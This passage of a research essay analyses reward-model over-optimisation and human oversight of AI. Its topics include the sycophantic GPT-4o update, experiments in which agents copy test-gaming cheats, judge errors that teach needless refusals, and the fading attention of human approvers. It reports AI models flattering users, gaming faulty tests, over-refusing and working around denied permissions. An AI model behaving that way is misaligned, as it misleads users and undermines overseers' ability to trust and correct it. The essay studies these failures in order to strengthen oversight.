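| 1,000 | 45.8 | 22.9 | 8.4 |
| 10,000 | 54.5 | 27.2 | about 0 |

A set of 10 answers rarely includes a flawed one, but a set of 10,000 includes about ten. One of those ten is chosen because its error is so large, so the chosen answer is no better than average.

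El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that as selection becomes stricter, the true result can rise and then fall back toward its level without any selection. Their proof covers a goal with an upper limit and noise that follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. They roughly estimate that a measure with a 0.9 correlation to the goal is safe only for selecting the top half of candidates, and that safely selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. They also showed that if errors are largest where outcomes are worst, selection can make the outcome worse without limit.

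Feedback from the surroundings may produce such errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users come to prefer whatever it has already shown them, and used a measure of satisfaction that underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, measured satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. But the version with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best version had a true score of 56,539. The simulation is a toy model, and they do not offer it as evidence about real platforms.

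It is less clear that reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found that the scores one open reward model gave to 16,000 texts written by a language model were close to normally distributed. Even a deliberate search for nonsense that would score highly found only modest scores. They warn that future rewards may behave differently, since heavy tails are common in the real world.

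### What happens when training pushes on a reward model

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured the effect of optimising language models against a proxy. They needed more human judgments than they could afford, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Finally, they used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

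The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. For best-of-n sampling, a simple curve fitted the result:

gold gain = d × (α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally write, and α and β are constants for a given reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers fitted the curve to choices among up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

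Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than guessing. Independent normal noise cannot explain why the gold score fell, because with such noise the real gain always rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

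In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion weights and asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They concluded that the useful amount of optimisation grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and the best achievable gain with the square root of that logarithm. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons roughly doubles the logarithm and raises its square root by about 40 percent. The square-root formula fitted their results well, although the plain logarithm fitted them almost as well. They selected among finished answers and did not train the language model itself, so the rule still needs to be tested in full training.

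A rise followed by a fall is common but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a scorer that gives every answer 5 points too many still ranks them correctly, so selection does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour some answers over others.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the reward signal and the outcome evidently diverged. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the model's proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 separate test questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. Of 320 test questions, 141 had gone from right to wrong by the end of training, and only 4 from wrong to right. The model's answers were also 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

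A reward signal can also do damage that the average score hides. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with another language model as judge. In one experiment, the judge accepted only answers it rated more than 98 percent likely to be right. It rated "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic 96 percent likely, so it rejected the answer. The model correctly answered twelve training questions about the capitals of former states, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model was tested on questions it had not trained on. It refused to name 98 percent of the capitals of former states that it had known before, but still named present-day capitals.

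The model still knew the answers. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94 percent of the capitals it had refused to name. In another experiment they changed only the twelve verdicts by hand, and the share of refusals rose from 5 to 90 percent. Isolated mistakes by a judge did much less harm. A model rewarded for a wrong answer learned to repeat it for that question, but hardly any of this carried over to new questions. Errors that follow a pattern are therefore more dangerous, because training can turn the pattern into a rule.

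### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what had happened.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The GPT‑4o update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means that something went wrong. But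 users sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them, and the new signal rewarded such agreement too.

OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account measures how much each change contributed. The explanation is still plausible, because *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people preferred sycophantic models to less sycophantic ones and trusted them more.

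The update had passed several checks before its release.

| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users | No release test tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test on a small group of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the update |
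| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some thought its behaviour slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy |

The A/B test was unlikely to catch this problem because it relied on users' approval, which the new signal had just trained the model to win. It was like checking the thermometer by the cold window against a second one on the same wall. The experts' unease was the only independent evidence of a problem. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good figures and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

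The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend, staff monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback helped reveal the problem because staff could consider what it meant. It had also helped cause the problem, because the training process could only raise the score.

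OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the goal was not at fault. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results look good.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A faulty signal can do more harm when AI agents see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each experiment following a plan fixed in advance. The agents, based on six leading models, had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. They were told not to get around the tests. They could honestly submit a correct program that failed, or report that the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce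 the wrong answer that the test required.

Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to see. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when given this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents given an empty record without it.

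Seeing a successful cheat had a much larger effect. Once the team's shared record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested, but not in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheating agent had been penalised, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the reviewed cheat also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy a cheat both because an "accepted" label works as permission and because the code shows them a method. Rejection removes the permission, but agents can still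 see the method, and every honest program still fails the test.

To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated by design, and no code carried an "accepted" label. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds, a factor of about 1.4 per round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

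This is positive feedback in Wiener's sense, because cheating in one round becomes part of the next round's input and adds to it. But most of the experiments tested a single step, where Vaid planted a cheat and counted how many agents copied it. The networks are better evidence for a complete loop, though even there the growth had limits. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

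Vaid's reviewer rejected the cheats before other agents saw them. The correction failed because it changed a label and left the copied code and the faulty test in place, not because it came too late. Timing did matter for warnings. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, only 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled, but 82 percent did if the system had already accepted it. In the networks, warnings held cheating to 12 percent after three rounds.

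All the tasks were programming problems with one bad test, so the rates may not apply to other work. Repairing the test would address the cause most directly, but someone would have to act on the honest agents' reports. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the cheating from spreading.

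### What better signals cost

**Several signals.** Averaging the scores of several judges removes the errors they don't share. For J equally noisy judges, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the average error as

variance for one judge × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. If the errors are independent, five judges reduce the variance to 20 percent. If the correlation is 0.5, five judges leave 60 percent, and a hundred judges still leave just over 50.

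Judges can agree and still share an error. If every judge scores an answer 10 points too high, the scores look the same as they would if the answer were 10 points better. Afrin and Shihab proved that no one can tell these two cases apart from the scores alone, so detecting a shared error requires an outside check.

Language models used as judges share errors. When one of Yue and Vance's judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually rejected it too, and a majority vote of five judges still made the model refuse most former capitals. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), averaging the judgments of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent reward hacking. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing group of unbiased reward models leads training to the right result, but notes that models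 built from the same base tend to make the same mistakes. Each extra judge also has to score every output. Another kind of check, such as looking up whether a cited court case exists, may therefore help more than another model, but many qualities have no such check.

An accuracy test kept out of training showed the legal model's decline while its reward was rising. But such a test has to cover the right failure. Overall accuracy would not have revealed the missing capitals, which the researchers found only when they looked at that category.

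A held-out test becomes less reliable if developers use it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose ten versions are equally good and the test has a typical error of 2 points. The top version will score about 3 points above the average by luck alone. Training a system against its monitor can also make the monitor less informative. Developers therefore need to leave some of their best information out of training and replace their tests from time to time.

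**Fresh human judgments.** As a model changes, people can compare its new answers, and developers can retrain the reward model on those comparisons. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of this, again with a large reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation decreased for about three rounds, then levelled off without disappearing. The best method trained the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the language model from its original weights each time. Models that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover.

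This method needs new labels in every round and a growing amount of computing, and it requires discarding earlier training. It also corrects only the reward model's errors, not those of the people who judge the responses. If people prefer flattery, more comparisons will train the reward model to reward flattery more accurately. Asking users a month later whether the advice helped would measure something closer to what they want, but it would delay the feedback by a month.

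Developers can also limit optimisation by stopping training early or penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like stopping early and did not improve the best gold score at a given distance from that starting point.

Kwa and colleagues showed why a penalty on distance may fail if errors have heavy tails. Suppose one output in a million mistakenly gets a score of 100,000. If training makes this output appear once in a thousand outputs, the average score rises by 100. With β set to 1, the penalty rises by only about 0.006, because the other 999 outputs have hardly changed.

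A cap on the score would prevent this. In the example with the flawed scorer, suppose scores are capped at 30 points above average and the system picks at random among the answers that reach the cap. With 10,000 answers, the real gain is then about 16.6 points, whereas picking the top-scoring answer gains nothing. But if the scorer had no flaw, the cap would reduce the real gain from 27.2 points to about 17.5. Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the scorer is flawed, so someone has to read a sample of the top-scoring answers before setting the cap.

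## Human oversight as a feedback loop

A person who reads a sample of a model's top-scoring answers may notice a fault that the score does not reflect. The main reason to have people oversee AI systems is that they know things about the goal and the outcome that the system's own feedback loop cannot measure. But overseers are part of a loop too, and they may get a poor signal, misread it or lack the power to act on it.

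*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) models human oversight as a cybernetic control loop. It defines oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, so a colleague happening to spot a mistake does not count. An organisation has to choose the overseers, train them and give them time, and it should judge their work by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe.

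### Four steps and three layers

Overseers monitor the system, assess the risk against the goals of oversight, and decide whether to intervene. After intervening, they monitor the system again to see the effect. The controlled system includes the AI model, the people who use it, and the rules they work under, so an intervention can change a rota or a protocol instead of the software.

One of the framework's examples is a hospital tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The tool marks suspicious regions, estimates the probability of bleeding and moves urgent scans up the queue. Suppose it marks a harmless calcium deposit as blood. The radiologist sees that the mark doesn't fit the image or the patient's history and judges that a false diagnosis could lead to needless treatment, so she overrides the tool and corrects the report. She is diagnosing the patient and overseeing the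 tool at the same time, which the framework treats as two roles.

Her correction protects one patient, but she can't tell from one scan whether the tool has become less accurate since the hospital changed its scanners. Gaube and colleagues therefore add slower layers of oversight that cover many cases at once.

| Layer | Overseers | Signal | Possible intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reading the scan | A conflict between the tool's output and the image or the patient's history | Override the tool and correct the report |
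| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers | Clusters of overrides, changes in alert rates, reports of near misses | Retrain the model, redesign its alerts or suspend its use |
| Compliance | Compliance officers and regulators | Audits and reports of harm | Order retraining, restrict the tool or withdraw its certification |

The systemic layer depends on what radiologists record. If a radiologist ignores a wrong mark without recording it, the patient is safe, but the senior staff have one fewer override to count. As in Ashby's water bath, correcting the effects of a fault hides the evidence that the fault exists.

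Gaube and colleagues give three preconditions for monitoring. The relevant information must be available in time, the overseers must notice it, and they must interpret it correctly. The CT tool's confidence score doesn't help if it goes only to a log that someone reads a week later, if the radiologist overlooks it among forty other marks, or if she doesn't know that the tool is unreliable on blurred images.

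To intervene, overseers need the skill, authority and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible in the time available without unacceptable drawbacks. If each of these five conditions holds in 90 percent of cases, independently of the others, all five hold in only 59 percent.

### Ashby's second loop

Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) describes a fast loop and a slow loop, and the difference between them resembles the difference between correcting a report and changing the tool. An animal survives only while certain essential variables, such as its body temperature, stay within limits. When one of them goes outside its limits, the slow loop changes how the animal usually responds to its surroundings.

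Ashby built a machine called the homeostat to demonstrate this. It had four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet whose movement affected the others. If a magnet swung too far, a switch in its unit changed how the unit responded, moving through 25 settings in a random order. The changes continued until all four magnets settled.

A hospital committee that restricts the CT tool to certain patients acts as a second loop. It has an advantage over the homeostat because it can investigate the cause of a fault instead of trying settings at random. But the homeostat's limits were fixed, whereas a committee can get used to a fault and stop treating it as one. Gaube and colleagues list this "normalisation of deviance" among the risks of systemic oversight. A hospital could guard against it by deciding in advance how many overrides will lead it to suspend the tool.

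In the second loop, the committee also has to wait for enough evidence before changing the tool. Suppose radiologists normally override the tool on 5 percent of scans, or 10 out of 200 a week. Chance alone will produce 14 or more overrides in about one week in eight, so a committee that reacted to every such week would often change a tool that was working as usual. An average of 14 or more a week over four weeks would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

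### When almost every alarm is false

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory separates two things that people often confuse: how well a reviewer can tell harmful cases from harmless ones, and how much evidence the reviewer wants before raising an alarm.

Suppose an AI agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. A reviewer flags 90 percent of the harmful actions and 5 percent of the harmless ones.

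harmful actions flagged = 100 × 0.90 = 90

harmless actions flagged = 99,900 × 0.05 = 4,995

share of flags that are right = 90 / 5,085 = 1.8%

More than 98 percent of the reviewer's flags are false alarms, although the reviewer judges 95 percent of all actions correctly. Someone who approved everything without looking would be right 99.9 percent of the time. Accuracy is therefore a misleading measure of this reviewer's work.

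The reviewer could demand more evidence before flagging an action. In the usual model, the apparent evidence of harm follows a normal distribution for harmless actions and the same distribution, shifted upward, for harmful ones. For this reviewer, the shift is 2.9 standard deviations. The table shows what happens if the threshold for flagging rises while the reviewer's ability stays the same. The last column shows how bad a missed harm would have to be, relative to a false alarm, for each threshold to be the best choice.

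| Harmless actions flagged | Harmful actions caught | Flags per 100,000 actions | Flags that are right | Relative cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 5,085 | 1.8% | about 590 |
| 0.5% | 64% | 563 | 11% | about 39 |
| 0.1% | 43% | 143 | 30% | about 9 |

A reviewer who raises fewer false alarms will miss more harmful actions, unless the evidence improves. With a shift of 4 standard deviations instead of 2.9, the reviewer could catch 92 percent of harmful actions while flagging only 0.5 percent of harmless ones. A clear description of what a command will delete may therefore help the reviewer more than an instruction to be careful.

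A stream of false alarms also changes the reviewer. If each flag takes a minute to investigate, 85 hours of work will uncover 90 harmful actions. The reviewer notices the time lost to an unnecessary check immediately, while a missed harm may come to light much later or not at all. Because people learn from the results of what they do, the reviewer learns to approve. Reviewers who look less closely find less, which makes checking seem even less worthwhile. This is positive feedback, and it can raise the threshold without anyone deciding to.

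### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Many experiments give people an AI system's advice and let them make the final decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance in standard deviations so that they could compare different tasks. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

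The result depended strongly on who was better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. The researchers illustrate this with tasks from one study that used the same design for each.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
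| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. If so, overseers will tend to become less useful as AI systems overtake them, unless they have information the system lacks.

Because these experiments mostly predate current language models, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) studied generative AI separately in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find papers and extract their results. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers, and its results were similar. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers themselves checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

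Both analyses measure average performance, but improving the average isn't quite the purpose of oversight. Gaube and colleagues count oversight as effective if people can detect a system's errors or take over when it fails, even if they don't improve on its average results. A reviewer who makes routine decisions slightly worse could still be worth having if she prevents a rare disaster. But the analyses do show that adding a person can make average performance worse.

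*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which established trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

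| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The suggestions were simulated and no patient was at risk, so the figures may not apply in a clinic. The study also compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced their accuracy below what they achieved unaided.

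A randomised trial in cardiology had a better result. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 percent of responses from AMIE, a medical language model. They usually spotted the fabrications, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. Because the 6.5 percent is based on the cardiologists' own reports, it could leave out fabrications they missed. Still, they were specialists examining a detailed answer in their own field, and so had much better conditions for review than a user facing an agent's fiftieth permission request of the day.

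### What people approve when agents ask

Many programming agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97 percent of these prompts. This rate doesn't prove that they are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents, so they evidently read some requests.

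A test with planted errors is more informative. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a test environment, and partway through each session one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check. The testers were not risking their own code, so real users might do better. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing different people. Still, it fits the expectation that attention fades over a long run of harmless prompts.

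People may also take more care over the code an agent writes than over its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. This is risky because an action can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

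Some prompts make close review nearly impossible. A prompt may ask for permission to run a script called "setup.py", for example, without showing what the script does, and paying closer attention would not help the user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases users had let actions go ahead automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some cases in both groups.

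Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar permission prompts, and also agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked. When a user denies a permission request, the agent typically looks for another way to reach its goal. This is useful if the user objected only to one command, but not if they objected to the goal itself, in which case they have to correct the goal.

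Experienced users seem to move from approving each step to watching for trouble. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 percent. But the experienced users interrupted about 9 percent of the agent's work steps, compared with 5 percent for new users. In another collection of real coding sessions, *SWE-chat* (2026), users rarely interrupted the agent but asked for corrections after about 46 percent of their prompts.

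So people do correct AI agents, mostly after they see a result they dislike. This works well for errors that are easy to undo, such as a misplaced button, but badly for those that aren't, such as a deleted database. It also misses faults that people can't see in the result. In *SWE-chat*, users pushed back about equally often whether they shared the coding or left all of it to the agent. But code written entirely by the agent introduced security flaws at about 3.8 times the rate of code written by people alone.

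In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse over months of use, because "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand work to an agent get less practice at the judgments they need when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this in 1983 as an irony of automation. If developers also use hurried approvals as training data, they may train agents to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

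The paper argues from earlier research, some of it on other uses of AI such as essay writing, and contains no new experiment. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent needs them to authorise actions while its plan is still running. The usage data partly support both sides, since experienced users interrupt more often but also approve more without looking.

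The proposed remedies include having people record their own judgment before they see the AI's, moving them regularly between tasks, and making sure the reviewer doesn't benefit from approving. All of these take extra time, and users may dislike them.

### A prescribing pilot in Utah

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physician review becomes lighter in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

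What could each stage detect? If an error occurs independently with probability p for each patient, the chance that n reviewed patients include at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to the three stages, assuming for illustration a weekly sample of 20.

| How often the error occurs | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | One weekly sample of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 patient in 20 | 99% | over 99.9% | 64% |
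| 1 patient in 100 | 63% | 98% | 18% |
| 1 patient in 1,000 | 10% | 33% | 2% |

While physicians approve prescriptions in advance, they can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. During that period, they will almost certainly see common errors, but probably not one that affects 1 patient in 1,000. They are less likely to catch an error if they don't recognise it every time. For an error that affects 1 patient in 100, the chance of catching it at least once among the first 100 patients is 63 percent if physicians recognise every case, but 39 percent if they recognise only half.

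Reviewing decisions afterwards for the next 400 patients adds evidence about the system but protects each patient less, because the patient may already have started the treatment. If the physicians find nothing wrong in all 500 reviews, and have missed nothing, there is good reason to think that the error rate is below about 0.6 percent. That is reassuring for a mild skin cream but not for a drug where an error can be fatal.

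A weekly sample of 20 would take about 50 weeks, on average, to include a 1-in-1,000 error. If the system served 1,000 patients a week, the error would have affected about 50 patients by then. The sample is much better at detecting a sudden change. If a software update made one prescription in five wrong, the next sample would almost certainly include a wrong one. The first 500 reviews could not reveal this problem, because they covered the system before the update.

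Some errors may escape all three stages. If physicians see only what the AI system saw, they won't know about a pregnancy that the patient forgot to mention. A treatment that irritates the skin may look reasonable on the day it is prescribed. Detecting these problems requires feedback from the patients some weeks later.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI system renews existing prescriptions, uses a different design. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then about 10 percent at random. Checking each class separately makes it harder for a good overall average to hide a fault that affects one kind of drug. Checking a percentage also means that the number of checks grows with the number of renewals. At 1,000 renewals a week, reviewers would check about 100, and they would find a 1-in-1,000 error after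 about 10 weeks on average instead of 50.

This did not satisfy the state's own medical licensing board. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter of concern in April 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's reply the next day, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026).

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the company running the acne pilot relief from certain rules for 12 months and requires it to follow an agreed safety protocol. The state says the agreement is not an endorsement. The weekly sample could take most of that period to include a 1-in-1,000 error, so a clean record at the end of the year would provide little evidence about rare harms.

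### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use the system to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

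Most of these abilities correspond to the preconditions in Gaube and colleagues' framework. The duty concerning automation bias is the least convincing, because awareness of a bias doesn't necessarily remove it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than developers who knew of none. They may have used agents more heavily, but knowing about incidents evidently did not make them careful.

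For some systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces, Article 14 generally also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their errors are independent, both will confirm one in 100. The protection is weaker if both people trust the same confidence score.

The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Some papers still give the old date, including *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), which appeared two weeks after the amendment took effect.

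### Can required oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argued that people often cannot do what these policies require. The requirement can then make a bad system look legitimate, because an agency can point to the person who checks its decisions. It can also shift the blame for a failure from the people who built or chose the system to the person who approved its output.

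The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Anthropic's experiment shows how unfair it can be to blame that person. If 86 percent of testers approve a dangerous command, a user who also approves it has made a common mistake, and the fault lies mainly with whoever made the prompt the last safeguard.

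Gaube and colleagues accept that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, but they argue that organisations can design it better and find out whether it works. They offer a template for recording who monitors what, with which signals and what authority, and they applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. But filling in a template doesn't show that the overseers would catch an error, and Gaube and colleagues admit that testing compliance with the law is difficult.

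Planted errors provide a more direct test. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a person who reviews 100 actions a day would see a harmful one about every ten days, so collecting 20 cases would take most of a year. An organisation could instead plant 20 known errors within a month and decide in advance that six or more misses count as a failure. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors would then fail by chance only about 1 percent of the time, while one who catches 50 percent would pass about 2 percent of the time.

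The test covers only errors that someone thought to plant, and it overstates reviewers' performance if they learn to recognise the planted ones. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use data on reviewers' attention for surveillance, and that reviewers may start trying to score well on the measure instead of reviewing well.

Green's remedy is close to this reply. He proposed that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what happens after a failed test. If reviewers miss half the planted errors and the organisation only disciplines or retrains them, Green's objection stands. To answer it, the organisation must be prepared to redesign the task or stop using the system. Contracts can help by keeping responsibility with the people who make these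 decisions. For example, Utah's agreement makes Nolla Health fully responsible for monitoring and forbids it to disclaim liability to users for medical harm.

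## Delay and speed in correcting AI systems

Even a reviewer who recognises every harmful action cannot stop one that is over before she sees it. Wiener devoted much of his 1960 article on automation to this problem.

### Wiener on two time scales

Wiener pointed to checkers programs that had learned to beat the people who programmed them. He used them to dispute the popular belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, and that people will therefore always be able to interfere with it.

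Wiener granted that people may, in principle, be able to understand any machine they build sooner or later, but nothing guarantees that they will do so in less time than the machine takes to act, or even within a given number of years. A machine that is faster than its owners at a limited task can create this problem even if it isn't more intelligent than they are. The owners may work out what it was doing long after it has finished, when their criticism is sound but can't change anything. Wiener concluded that people's understanding of their machines has to develop in step with the machines' performance.

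Wiener's example was a driver who hits a wall before he can react to seeing it. At 100 kilometres per hour, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 42 metres before he touches the brake. He then travels perhaps another 55 metres while braking, and better brakes shorten only this second distance.

The last step of Wiener's argument is that people who are able to change a machine's course may not know that they need to. He compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia (tabes dorsalis), whose muscles are sound but who fall because they can't feel where their legs are. He wrote that ataxia "can be quite as much of a deprivation as paralysis". A company that has an off switch but doesn't know what its system is doing is in a similar position. Learning machines make this more likely, because their designers and operators lose sight of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its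 conclusions.

The comparison also suggests that logs and audits can be a partial remedy for AI systems, as watching their feet is for these patients, provided that the system doesn't act faster than people can read them.

### Four delays

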